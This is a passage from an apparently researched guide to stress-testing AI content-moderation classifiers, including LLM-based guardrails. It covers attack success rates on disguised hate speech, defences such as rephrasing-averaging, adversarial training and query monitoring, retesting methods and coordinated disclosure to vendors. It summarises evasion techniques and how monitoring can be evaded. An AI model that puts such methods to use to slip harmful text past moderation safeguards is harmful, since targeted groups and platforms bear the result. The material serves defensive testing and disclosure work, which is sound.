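Of all the systems tested, the two built on language models missed the fewest and the most toxic texts. NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest but flagged about half or more of the harmless texts, while Llama Guard missed the most but flagged fewer harmless ones. Much of this gap is probably because NeMo Guardrails flags text more readily in general. The attack had selected the harmless texts for looking toxic, so they aren't typical comments, and only 126 of them came from tweets.

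Zhu and colleagues call the first two columns attack success rates, but they are miss rates, which include texts that a system would have missed before any alteration. Llama Guard's 77.2% could therefore come partly from insults that its policy never prohibited, since the test covered toxicity in general and not just hate. Detoxify was at a disadvantage on the Jigsaw texts because the researchers had tuned them against detectors trained on the same Wikipedia comments, so Detoxify was more likely to share any weaknesses that came from that data.

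The test used 38,539 altered Jigsaw texts, which would give a margin of error of 0.4 points if they were independent. But many are different alterations of the same comment, so the effective sample is smaller. Chandrahas's software accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related texts when calculating the confidence interval. For an attack test, a group would be all the versions of one original comment.

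More recent language models have their own weaknesses, as the tests with rewritten Chinese posts and soft hate showed. Su and colleagues also found that models caught more soft hate when given the unstated steps of the argument. In the widest comparison so far, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Yang and colleagues reduced detection to below 1% across thirteen moderation systems, while more than 86% of readers still recognised the harmful content.

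### Why the results cannot form one ranking

Altering content weakened every kind of system tested in these studies, commercial or free, with or without a large language model. Alecci and colleagues found that commercial image-moderation services were vulnerable too. The effect depended heavily on the kind of alteration. Rewording substantially affected the four APIs, but translation barely did. In HateBench, misspellings worked less well than TextFooler against all three detectors.

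They do not agree on which system is best. OpenAI's text-moderation appears in three of the comparisons, with very different results:

| Study | What the figure measures | Result for text-moderation | Position in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Flagged hateful texts that escaped attacks aimed at the detector | 73–97% | About level with Perspective and TweetHate |
| Zhu and colleagues | Toxic texts missed, after tuning on other detectors | 22–36% | Behind NeMo Guardrails, ahead of Llama Guard |
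| Achara and Chhabra | Change in the share of all comments flagged after rewording | 20–32 points | Largest change of four |

These figures cannot be converted into one another. Calculating an ASR for the third row would require knowing which comments were hateful and which of those the service flagged before and after rewording. The second row doesn't include how many texts each system missed before the attack. The studies also used different thresholds and definitions of harm, and only one tuned its texts against the systems it tested.

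Combining the systems' ranks from each study would not solve the problem. Perspective and text-moderation performed about equally under direct attack in HateBench, but text-moderation changed about twice as much as Perspective in the rewording test, so the combined order would depend on which study had more weight. None of the three studies tested both Llama Guard and Clarifai, so their relative positions would depend entirely on how each compared with text-moderation in separate tests.

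A combined ranking would also be of little use to someone buying a detector now, because text-moderation, the only system in all three studies, is no longer available, and Perspective soon won't be. A publisher choosing between current services needs a new side-by-side test of them, with the result for each text released so that readers can run paired tests.

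## Retesting after a defence or a model update

The results of a robustness test apply to the system as it was on the day of the test. Vendors later retrain their models, sometimes without announcing it, and publishers add defences. Either change can make an old attack success rate (ASR) out of date. To find out whether a change made evasion harder, a tester has to attack the changed system from scratch and check whether it now flags more harmless text.

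### How the main defences work

Normalising a text means replacing look-alike characters with ordinary letters, removing invisible ones and correcting the spelling before the detector scores it, to recover something close to the original words. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, conclude that such methods work well against misspellings but less well against common synonyms and rewritten sentences, which contain no errors to correct. A spelling corrector can also turn harmless slang or an unfamiliar name into a different word.

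Chai and colleagues propose a broader defence. A language model writes several rephrasings of each incoming text, the detector scores all of them along with the original, and software averages the scores. Suppose an attack has lowered a text's score to 0.10, but the detector gives each of five rephrasings 0.70. The average is 0.60, so the text is still above a threshold of 0.5. The idea is that an attack finds one wording that the detector gets wrong, while the detector should judge most other wordings correctly. The researchers derive a minimum probability of a correct decision:

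P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² ÷ ((*N* + 1) × δ²)

Here *N* is the number of rephrasings, σ² is the variance of the scores across wordings, and δ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, the minimum is 0 without rephrasings and 0.83 with five. But the formula holds only if the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold and the errors on different wordings are independent. Averaging will not help with implicit hate that the detector misses in every wording. The language model might also tone down a hateful text or refuse to rephrase it.

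In adversarial training, developers attack their own model with altered texts, add those texts to its training data with the correct labels, and retrain it. The model learns to recognise the kinds of alteration the developers included, but may remain vulnerable to others.

A site can also combine several detectors, so that an attack has to fool most of them at once. This works best if the detectors have different weaknesses. Chai and colleagues cite an experiment in which texts tuned against one classifier also fooled two classifiers of other designs 85% and 90% of the time. The rule for combining decisions also affects how many harmless comments are flagged. If a site flags a comment whenever either of two detectors does, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments, the pair may wrongly flag up to 10%.

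Chai and colleagues compared these approaches on a classifier that detects rumours in tweets, so the ASRs below may not carry over to hate speech. They assumed the attacker knew the detector's details. All rows except the last use a single classifier, BERT.

| Defence | Misspellings | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
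| Clean-up by a language model | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Averaging over rephrasings | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Averaging over rephrasings and five classifiers | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Chai and colleagues write that changing the model is generally more effective than cleaning up its input. But in their own results, adversarial training reduced the attack success rate much less than having a language model clean up the input did. The clean-up even worked better than averaging over rephrasings when the attack rephrased the text.

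#### Watching for repeated queries

A vendor can also detect attacks from the pattern of queries. Software such as TextFooler sends hundreds of versions of one text that differ by only a few words, which few ordinary customers would do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a study of image classifiers, proposed training a model to spot runs of similar queries. This method easily detected the leading attacks of the time, but the study also introduced a general strategy for attacking such monitoring.

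Later work found further problems. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that comparing queries one pair at a time can produce false alarms, and that attackers can adapt their changes to stay below the similarity limit. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that harmless queries, such as stills from a security camera, can look like an attack. Many people pasting the same slogan into a comment section could have the same effect. The 2026 paper also discusses flagging accounts that send many inputs on which the classifier is nearly undecided, but an attacker who has found such inputs is probably already close to success.

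Monitoring can't stop a text that somebody prepared elsewhere and submits only once. A vendor may also struggle to trace an attack to one commenter when a publisher sends all its users' comments through a single account. If monitoring blocks a tester's account, the ASR will fall even though the classifier has not changed. The tester should log blocks separately from flagged texts and submit some texts altered in advance.

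#### Sending posts to people

Human reviewers can recognise disguises that software misses, but only in posts that reach them. According to Yang and colleagues, platforms typically send reviewers ambiguous, high-risk or contested cases. An altered comment that scores too low for review is published without anyone checking it.

A retest should report how many altered texts would be removed, how many would be reviewed and how many would be published. Reviewers can find some of the published ones by reading user reports and a random sample of unflagged comments.

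### ToxicTrap and adversarial training

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Amazon, was an early test of adversarial training for toxicity classifiers. It introduced ToxicTrap, a family of attacks that rank the words of a text by their influence on the classifier's output and then replace them with synonyms or misspellings. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the text benign. For a multilabel classifier, which can label one comment as both a threat and an insult, the attack must remove every toxic label, a stricter test than removing the hate label alone.

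The researchers attacked three classifiers they had trained themselves, retrained them on altered texts, and ran the attack again on the retrained versions:

| Classifier | ASR before | After training on ToxicTrap texts | After training on texts from five other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or benign | 99.3% | 60.3% | Not reported |
| Wikipedia comments, multilabel | 98.8% | 71.7% | Not reported |
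| Tweets: hateful, offensive or benign | 72.2% | 11.2% | 6.1% |

Retraining greatly improved the tweet classifier, but most attacks on the multilabel classifier still succeeded. The attacks that still succeeded also took more effort. On tweets, training on ToxicTrap texts raised the average share of words they changed from 19% to 33%, so some of the altered tweets may have lost their original meaning.

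The last column shows how the tweet classifier handled an attack absent from its training, a second version of ToxicTrap that ranks words differently. This attack succeeded 8.3% of the time. However, the five training attacks used many of the same misspellings and lists of synonyms, and Bespalov and colleagues suggest that shared patterns could explain the result. They retested only with fast searches. A slower search that explored more combinations had succeeded on 90% of tweets before retraining, and they do not report how it performed afterwards.

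Training on ToxicTrap texts barely changed F1 on clean tweets, which went from 0.730 to 0.738. Training on the five other attacks lowered F1 to 0.685, and average recall across the three classes fell from 0.710 to 0.641. If the whole fall was in the small hate class, recall for hate dropped by about 21 percentage points. A buyer would need the figures for each class to judge whether the extra robustness was worth the worse performance on clean tweets.

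### A defence against misplaced flags for negation

In February 2026, *Not-in-Perspective* presented a defence against a different error. Perspective gives high toxicity scores to sentences in which "not" cancels an insult, such as "you are not an idiot". Flagging these sentences is over-moderation, so this defence has to lower their scores.

The defence is a wrapper, a program that processes text before and after Perspective scores it. It uses grammatical analysis to find the phrases that "not" negates, splits the sentence around them and gets a score for each part. If a negated phrase would score above 0.5 without the "not", the wrapper replaces its score *s* with 1 − *s*. It then averages the scores, weighting each part by its share of the words.

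For example, a ten-word sentence might contain seven harmless words that score 0.10 and a three-word negated insult that would score 0.90 without "not". The wrapper reverses 0.90 to 0.10, so the sentence scores 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.10.

The researchers inserted "not" before offensive words in comments from two Jigsaw test sets, which gave them 382 and 418 sentences. Accuracy was the share that scored as non-toxic:

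| Method | 382 sentences | 418 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective alone | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Wrapper, weights from word counts | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Wrapper, weights estimated from extra queries | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Replacing negated words with antonyms | 0.37–0.42 | 0.40 |

These figures overstate what the test shows. The researchers treated every test sentence as non-toxic, so a filter that flagged nothing would have scored 1.00. But some sentences were still toxic, because "not" appeared only before certain words. In one comment described in the paper, other highly toxic words remained.

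Averaging can also lower scores without any handling of negation. On one sentence, averaging the parts alone lowered Perspective's score from 0.80 to 0.20, while the full wrapper lowered it to 0.11. The same averaging could hide a real insult in a long comment that contains "not" elsewhere. The wrapper therefore needs testing on toxic comments with and without negation before a publisher relies on it.

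### From text-moderation to omni-moderation

For OpenAI's service, the change tested was a new model, omni-moderation. Becker and colleagues attacked it with the same software and starting texts that Shen and colleagues had used against text-moderation. The attack success rates for text-moderation come from Shen and colleagues' study.

| Attack | text-moderation | omni-moderation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
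| DeepWordBug | 0.728 | 0.711 | −0.017 |
| TextBugger | 0.833 | 0.772 | −0.061 |
| PWWS | 0.903 | 0.860 | −0.043 |
| TextFooler | 0.974 | 0.991 | +0.017 |
| TextFooler, identity words left alone | 0.955 | 0.825 | −0.130 |
| Paraphrase | 0.939 | 0.920 | −0.019 |

The attack success rate (ASR) changed by 0.05 on average, and five of the six changes were decreases. The two TextFooler results together suggest a real improvement. The unrestricted version often succeeds by changing the name of the targeted group, which can make the text no longer hateful. When the restricted version succeeds, the text is nearly always still hateful. Its ASR fell by 0.13, so it succeeded less often at disguising hateful text.

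The unrestricted attack also needed more queries, up from an average of 222 to 310, and changed more of the words, up from 11.0% to 13.9%. Only seven of the ten successful texts that the researchers checked were still equivalently hateful, compared with 93% in the original study. The small rise in the attack's ASR is therefore weak evidence that omni-moderation is easier to evade.

With about 114 eligible texts, the fall of 0.13 is the only change in the table that chance would not easily explain. Differences in how the two teams ran the attack are also unlikely to explain it, because the same attack's ASR changed much less for Perspective and TweetHate in the rerun.

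The threshold is a more serious problem. Becker and colleagues kept text-moderation's threshold of 0.37, but a score of 0.37 may not mean the same thing in omni-moderation. If the new model gives higher scores to all kinds of text, it will flag more altered hate speech and more harmless comments. The attack results do not include either model's false-positive rate at 0.37, so they cannot rule this out.

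Even if the improvement is real, omni-moderation remains easy to evade. DeepWordBug, the least successful attack, still had an attack success rate of 71%. Eight of the ten successful texts checked were as hateful as the originals, so roughly 57% of eligible texts evaded detection while remaining as hateful. Texts tuned on local imitations got past omni-moderation 22% to 27% of the time, compared with 25% to 33% for text-moderation.

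### Run the attack again

Resending old altered texts shows only whether the new system catches those texts, not whether it is harder to attack. Suppose an attack gets 80 of 100 eligible texts past a detector, and the vendor then trains the detector on those 80 altered texts. When the tester resends them, only four get through, so the ASR appears to have dropped from 80% to 4%. But when the tester reruns the attack on the 100 original texts, it finds new alterations that get 70 of them past the detector, so the ASR has dropped by only 10 percentage points.

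An updated model is in effect a different detector, so retesting it with texts tuned against the old model has the same problem as tuning texts against one detector and sending them to another. In a second experiment, Chai and colleagues scored all their defences on the same stored texts. Their best defence had an attack success rate of only 13% against an attack it had not been trained on, but this does not show how often the attack would succeed if someone ran it directly against that defence.

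Resending old adversarial texts is a quick way to check whether a vendor has fixed particular examples. For a full retest, the tester should reselect the eligible samples, since the new system may flag different clean texts, and compare attack success rates on the texts that both versions flag. The tester should keep the starting texts, permitted changes and query budgets the same. If the vendor still offers a snapshot of the old model, the tester can attack both versions on the same day. Otherwise, an unchanged detector can serve as a control.

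The attack also has to suit the defence. Testers should try synonyms and rewording against a spelling corrector, because misspellings alone would make it look stronger than it is. Defences that use random rephrasings may give the same text a different score each time, so testers should send each text that evades detection several times. People also need to check the new altered texts, since getting past a stronger detector may require changes that remove the hate.

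### Check for new false positives

A system can appear more robust just because it flags more texts of every kind, including harmless ones. In this invented example, an update adds 0.20 to every text's score, up to a maximum of 1. There are 100 hateful texts, which all score 0.80 when clean, and 1,000 harmless comments. The attack alters the hateful texts without using the detector, so it produces the same texts before and after the update.

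| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 60 altered hateful texts | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 20 altered hateful texts | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 20 altered hateful texts | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 800 harmless comments | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 150 harmless comments | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 50 harmless comments | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| ASR with a threshold of 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| Harmless comments flagged with a threshold of 0.5 | 5% | 20% |

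The ASR has fallen by three quarters, but the detector is no better at telling hateful texts from harmless ones. If the tester raises the threshold to 0.7 to bring the false-positive rate back to 5%, the ASR returns to 80%. If the threshold is left unchanged, a site that receives 10,000 harmless comments a day would wrongly flag 2,000 of them instead of 500.

Testers should score the same harmless texts before and after any change, and compare attack success rates at equal false-positive rates. The harmless texts should include ordinary comments, comments that name the groups in the hateful texts, and comments with misspellings. A detector trained on disguised hate could learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate, and a test with only correctly spelled harmless texts would not reveal this.

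The opposite error can also make a defence look good. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025, *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*) tried to make toxicity classifiers more robust by switching off attention heads, small components that help a model relate words to one another. In one classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, switching off a single head raised accuracy on altered texts from almost zero to about 71%.

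These were stored texts that had fooled the original classifier, and most were harmless. The attack started with 583 toxic and 6,817 harmless comments and could change the classifier's decision in either direction. It succeeded on 2,415 comments, so at least 1,832 of those were harmless comments that the classifier wrongly labelled toxic after the attack. A classifier that never flagged anything would have classified at least 76% of these texts correctly, so the improvement could come largely from flagging less.

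According to the paper's abstract, accuracy on clean text fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. But in its detailed results, switching off the same head lowered accuracy on a balanced set of clean comments from 79.9% to 68.3%. Reporting results separately for toxic and harmless texts would show how much of the gain came from catching disguised toxicity.

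## Reporting results to vendors and publishing them

Knowing how to get past a commercial detector is useful both to the vendor and to people who want to post hate. In coordinated disclosure, testers tell the vendor about a weakness before publishing it and allow time for a response. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, trace the practice to about 30 years of experience in software security and propose an equivalent for flaws in machine learning models.

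### What HateBench's authors told the vendors

Shen and colleagues sent their draft paper and labelled dataset to OpenAI, Google's Jigsaw and the developers of the open-source detectors, with a letter pointing out the high attack success rates. OpenAI and Jigsaw acknowledged the letter, but the open-source developers had not replied when the paper appeared.

An acknowledgement shows only that somebody received the letter, not that the company reproduced the attacks, considered them serious or changed anything. Shen and colleagues report no further response, and they don't give the date of the letter or a deadline for replies. Omni-moderation, which OpenAI released in September 2024, later proved slightly harder to attack than the model they had tested, but without the date of the letter readers can't tell whether the disclosure contributed.

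The labelled dataset would have let each company check its accuracy on clean text. To reproduce the attacks, they would also have needed the altered texts or the exact attack settings, including the thresholds, which the published paper omits. Shen and colleagues do not say whether they sent either.

### What later studies did

Three studies from 2026 handled disclosure differently.

| Study | Contact with vendors | Access to code and data |
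|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Sent the draft and labelled data | On request, after a review of each applicant |
| Becker and colleagues | None, because the first team had already written | On request |
| Yang and colleagues | None before submission; promised to notify six vendors after acceptance | Public, without tools tuned to a particular vendor |
| Alecci and colleagues | None mentioned | The authors state that they release their materials |

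Becker and colleagues explain that their findings were very similar to the original ones, which the detectors' owners already knew about. That is a good reason not to write to Jigsaw again, but a weaker one for not writing to OpenAI, because Becker's team attacked a newer OpenAI model that Shen and colleagues never tested. OpenAI could have used the results to see which weaknesses the new model still had.

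Yang and colleagues defend their decision at more length, arguing that the weakness comes from a general mismatch between how people see text and how models process it, so no vendor could remove it alone. They also argue that a lasting fix requires changes inside the models, because training on examples or adjusting prompts does not generalise, and that vendors can design those changes only with the full published method.

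Neither argument rules out giving notice. A vendor that can't remove a weakness can still warn its customers or send more of the heavily formatted posts to human reviewers. The researchers could also have shared the full method by sending vendors the draft privately, as Shen and colleagues did. The public version of the paper lists it as accepted by a conference but describes notifying the vendors as a future step. The six vendors (Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Enkrypt AI) may therefore have had no notice before the paper became public.

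Alecci and colleagues do not mention contacting the makers of the three image services they tested. Private notice might have been especially useful to Amazon, because colour inversion worked far better against its service than against the other two. A weakness this specific to one product may be simple to fix. For example, Amazon could also check an inverted copy of each image, though this would require extra processing and might produce more false positives.

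### How a classifier weakness differs from a software bug

A software vendor can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code without affecting other users, but a classifier rarely has a faulty line to change. The vendor can instead retrain it, clean up its input or lower its threshold, and each of these can make it flag more harmless text. A vendor that promises a fix should therefore also report the new false-positive rate.

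The severity of a classifier weakness is a rate. A typical software exploit either works on a given version or doesn't, while an attack on a detector works on some texts and fails on others. Cattell and colleagues note that it is complex to evaluate the impact of weaknesses in machine learning models, and that the existing disclosure system has no precedent for it. The attack success rate (ASR) alone can be misleading because it ignores the attacker's effort. For an attacker with many texts and a limited number of queries, a more useful figure is:

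hateful escapes per 1,000 queries = 1,000 × adjusted success rate ÷ average queries per text

A report to a vendor should contain both an attack's success rate and the number of queries it used, because the two can rank attacks differently. The adjusted success rate counts only texts that evade detection and remain as hateful towards the same group. Against Perspective in HateBench, TextFooler had an adjusted rate of 0.71 and used 329 queries per text, or about 2 successes per 1,000 queries. Paraphrasing had an adjusted rate of 0.29 but used only 19 queries per text, or about 15 successes per 1,000 queries. Paraphrasing is therefore the greater threat if someone wants to flood a site, though TextFooler is more likely to get one particular message through.

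One weakness can affect many customers, and often several vendors. When an API vendor updates its model, all customers get the new version at once, and those who have set their own thresholds have to check them again. Developers of downloadable models can publish a better version, but they can't replace the copies other people are already running, and they may not know who is running them.

A fixed weakness may return if the vendor adds the reported texts to its training data but later retrains the model on different data. The vendor can guard against this by testing every new version on the reported texts. The tester can send the vendor only some of the altered texts and keep the rest to check the fix.

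### A report that a vendor can act on

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms for reporting flaws in AI systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They found that people who report flaws want short forms, while recipients want enough detail to reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. The developers they consulted said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it (such as through an API or website) and the reporter's location, which determines which laws apply. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

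Recipients also need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, since this affects how quickly they have to act. Only two of the 12 forms asked about this. A tester should include it even if the form has no field for it.

The following example uses invented numbers for a fictional service. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Replacing words with synonyms gets about half of the hateful texts that the service normally flags past it, with their hateful meaning intact |
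| System | Example Moderation, snapshot of 14 August 2026, public API, paid account, requests sent from Germany |
| Test dates | 2–5 November 2026; the scores of 50 control texts stayed the same throughout |
| Threshold | 0.62 in the hate category, at which the service flags 50 of 1,000 harmless comments (5%) |
| Eligible samples | 412 of 600 hateful texts |
| Attack | Synonyms only, names of groups left alone, at most 100 queries per text, no use of scores |
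| ASR | 247 of 412, or 60% (55–65%) |
| Human check | 102 of 120 randomly chosen escapes were equivalently hateful, or 85% (78–90%); three annotators read each text |
| Adjusted success rate | 51% (about 45–57%) |
| ASR by targeted group | Disability: 71 of 96 (74%); nationality: 118 of 195 (61%); religion: 58 of 121 (48%) |
| Reproduction files | 187 altered texts with their originals, a log of every call, the attack settings and software versions |
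| Kept back | 60 altered texts, for checking a fix |
| Publication status | Not public; two other vendors whose services have the same weakness received reports on the same day |
| Proposed timeline | Report sent on 17 November 2026; reply by 1 December; the vendor's own measurements by 15 January 2027; publication on 15 February |

The vendor can check each step of this report separately. If its engineers send the 187 altered texts to the same snapshot and the service flags most of them, the two set-ups differ somewhere, and the log should help the engineers find the difference. If the service flags few of them, the vendor and the tester can then discuss whether the texts break the vendor's policy, so the tester should attach the vendor's published definition of hate to the report.

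Breaking down the ASR by group helps the vendor decide what to fix first. In the example, attacks succeed much more often on texts about disabled people than on texts about religious groups, so the vendor might start by looking for more training data about disability. This difference would not be visible from the overall ASR of 60% alone.

The proposed timeline allows 90 days, a common period in software security. Retraining a model may take longer, but 90 days should be enough to reproduce the results, warn customers and take temporary steps such as sending more borderline posts to reviewers. A tester can reasonably extend the deadline for a vendor that is making progress and gives a date. The tester should also invite the vendor to correct factual errors and offer to publish its response, but should not let the vendor decide whether the results are published.

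The altered texts are hate speech, and the first person to open a report may be a support worker who isn't expecting them, so the tester should send them separately from the summary, encrypted and with a warning. Tests of image services carry a further legal risk. Longpre and colleagues warn that merely possessing or submitting images of child sexual abuse may be a crime, even as evidence of a flaw. A tester who comes across such material should stop, attach nothing and contact the appropriate authority.

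### Where to send it

Companies commonly invite outside reports through bug bounties, which pay people for finding certain flaws. These programmes are poorly suited to reports about evading a hate speech detector.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not conventional security vulnerabilities. It covers risks from AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of defeating account controls. General ways of bypassing its content policies are out of scope unless the reporter can demonstrate an effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that could lead directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A detector's failure to catch half of the altered hate speech could meet the first condition but would often fail the second, because the remedy may be to retrain the whole model.

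The programme can deal with intermittent flaws. In one category of attacks on AI agents, OpenAI accepts a report only if the behaviour occurs in at least 50% of attempts. It could set a similar minimum for moderation, such as an adjusted success rate on a fixed number of texts.

In its criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) accepted cases in which an attacker could reliably cause a misclassification in a security control and exploit it. A tester might have argued that a hate speech filter was such a control. But in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek, Google introduced a separate reward programme for AI vulnerabilities, which excludes content-related issues. Google still encourages researchers to report those issues, but does not consider a reward programme the right way to handle them.

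The survey by Longpre and colleagues also covers organisations that accept reports about any company's systems. The table shows six of the 12 forms.

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | 8–9 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | No | Yes |
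| OpenAI's content report form | Safety incidents in OpenAI's systems | 6–9 | No | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 6 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 | Yes | Yes |

The survey includes no form from Microsoft or Amazon. A tester who plans to test Azure AI Content Safety or Amazon Comprehend should write to the company's security contact before starting and ask whether it treats evasion of a classifier as a vulnerability and which team would handle a report.

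Writing directly to the team behind the detector may work better than filling in a bounty form. Shen and colleagues wrote directly to the companies, and both replied. If a vendor doesn't respond, the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities, can act as an intermediary. It accepts vulnerability reports, so the tester may have to explain why a weakness in a moderation filter counts as a vulnerability.

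#### Telling several vendors at once

An attack that works on one detector often works on others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same weakness. The tester therefore has to notify every affected vendor, preferably on the same day.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required fields and up to 30 in total, to make reporting easier. It turns the answers into a machine-readable file that the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. The service doesn't store reports centrally by default, which reduces the risk that someone could steal a collection of reports on unfixed flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that a coordination centre label each report and that organisations subscribe to the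 labels that concern them. Meta, for example, could receive every report about a particular version of its Llama models.

Nobody has yet shown that a reporting system like FLARE-AI leads to faster fixes. Security researchers tried early versions using flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues did not measure its effect on the number of reports or the speed of response, which they leave to future work.

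In a comparative test, the tester can send each vendor the shared method and only that vendor's results, and keep the full comparison for publication. A vendor doesn't need its competitors' results to fix its own product, and withholding them makes it harder for the vendor to use an unpublished ranking in its advertising.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

Before sending any queries, a tester should read each vendor's terms and save a dated copy. The tester should mainly check whether the terms restrict automated requests, extra accounts or the publication of benchmark results. Some studies train a local imitation of a detector on its outputs, so the tester should also look for limits on using outputs to build other models. If the terms are unclear, getting written permission is safer than guessing. Yang and colleagues state that they sent all their queries through standard interfaces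 and under each vendor's published terms for research.

Sending hateful text to a moderation API is an ordinary use of the product, unlike posting it on a platform such as Twitch. But the vendor may still suspend the account because of the repeated queries used in an attack. The tester can reduce this risk by telling the vendor in advance which account will run the test and when.

Researchers would have firmer protection under a safe harbour, a company promise or legal provision that those who act in good faith and follow certain rules will not face legal action or lose their accounts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends extending this protection to people who test AI systems for weaknesses, and adopting standard report templates and rules of engagement. Longpre and colleagues call safe harbours essential for good-faith security research.

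A vendor that promises not to act against researchers has to decide who qualifies, which is difficult. Somebody who wants to spread hate could claim to be testing a filter, and the queries might look the same. Rules can separate the two by requiring testers to register an account, stay within a query limit, keep altered texts off public pages and report what they find. But a vendor could use strict rules to exclude critics or delay publication. The promise also covers only the vendor's own actions, so it doesn't protect a researcher from other companies or a government.

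#### Access under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to access data from platforms, but not from vendors of moderation APIs. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures companies take against them. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

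A researcher could use this route to request data on how a platform's filter classified posts that users later reported as hateful. The data would show how often real attempts to disguise hate speech succeed, which no API test can measure. But the article does not give researchers permission to post altered hate speech on the platform as a test.

The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year under Article 37, and Article 15 requires providers to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Testers could use these figures to learn how a filter performs in normal use, but an error rate for ordinary posts is weak evidence of robustness.

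### The US visa policy

Noncitizen researchers in the United States face an immigration risk that vendors cannot remove. The US government has adopted a policy aimed at people it considers complicit in censoring Americans online. On its face, the policy authorises immigration investigations but does not require officials to deny visas or deport anyone, according to Ars Technica's *Judge: Trump can't deport researchers just for working in content moderation* (2026).

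On 9 March 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute and Protect Democracy sued on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. They argue that the policy punishes researchers, fact-checkers and trust and safety workers for their perceived views. They also allege that fear of it has led some researchers to cut back their work or reconsider staying in the country. These claims come from the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), which gives one side of the case.

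On 14 July, the federal court in Washington suspended the policy while the lawsuit continues. The court found that the coalition would probably succeed in showing that the policy discriminates by viewpoint, according to a summary by internetcases (2026). The court accepted that the policy can legitimately apply to foreign officials who use state power to censor. But the policy also applies to private researchers and advocates because their work favours content moderation, and the court found that these unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the legitimate ones.

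The ruling is temporary, and the two sides have continued to argue about what it covers. The Knight Institute lists a partly successful request for clarification, followed by an order for further legal arguments. A research team should not treat the matter as settled.

Robustness tests could attract attention under such a policy, because a finding that filters miss hate speech can sound like a call to remove more posts. Team members who are not US citizens should be able to get advice from an immigration lawyer before the project starts. They should also be free to choose whether their names appear on letters to vendors and on the paper. The team should settle whose names will appear early, because a disclosure letter may circulate widely inside a company and names can't be removed afterwards.

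### Open or restricted release

After the disclosure period, the tester has to decide who can have the attack code and the altered texts. Both Shen et al. and Becker et al. keep theirs on Zenodo, a research archive, and require people to request access. Shen et al. review each applicant by hand because the files contain hate speech and code for attacking live services.

The case for restricting access is strongest for the altered texts, because anyone could post them immediately without technical skill, and each has already got past a named detector. Texts tuned against a retired model are still a risk because many of them also work on other systems. Restricting access also makes it harder for vendors to train on the texts, which keeps the texts useful for testing.

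Supporters of open release point out that restricting access does little to stop a capable attacker. TextFooler and similar attacks are already free to download, and anyone with an image editor can invert a picture's colours. Yang and colleagues argue that defenders can't protect against an attack they can't study. They published their datasets, evaluation software and a basic version of their attack, but withheld search tools ready for use against a particular vendor's API. They accept that a skilled attacker could rebuild the method from the paper alone.

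Restricted access also gives the original authors control over who can check their work. They may answer slowly or favour established universities over an engineer at a small publisher. Requests may go unanswered after they change jobs.

The HateBench rerun shows that restricted release can still allow serious scrutiny. Becker and colleagues obtained the attack code and the 120 original texts, and used them to find that the original study had applied two different thresholds to OpenAI's detector. However, the restricted files lacked the code for generating and labelling the dataset and for running the detectors on it, so the team had to write its own.

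Official checks of the study may also have been incomplete. Some conferences ask volunteers to run a paper's code and confirm that it produces the published results. Shen and colleagues recommended that these volunteers attack only TweetHate, to avoid affecting the commercial services. Volunteers who followed this advice would not have checked any of the attack results for Perspective or OpenAI. Shen and colleagues could have partly addressed this by supplying saved responses from both services, which would have let the volunteers recalculate the published rates without sending any queries.

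Different files carry different risks, so a tester doesn't have to make one decision for everything:

| Material | Suggested access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
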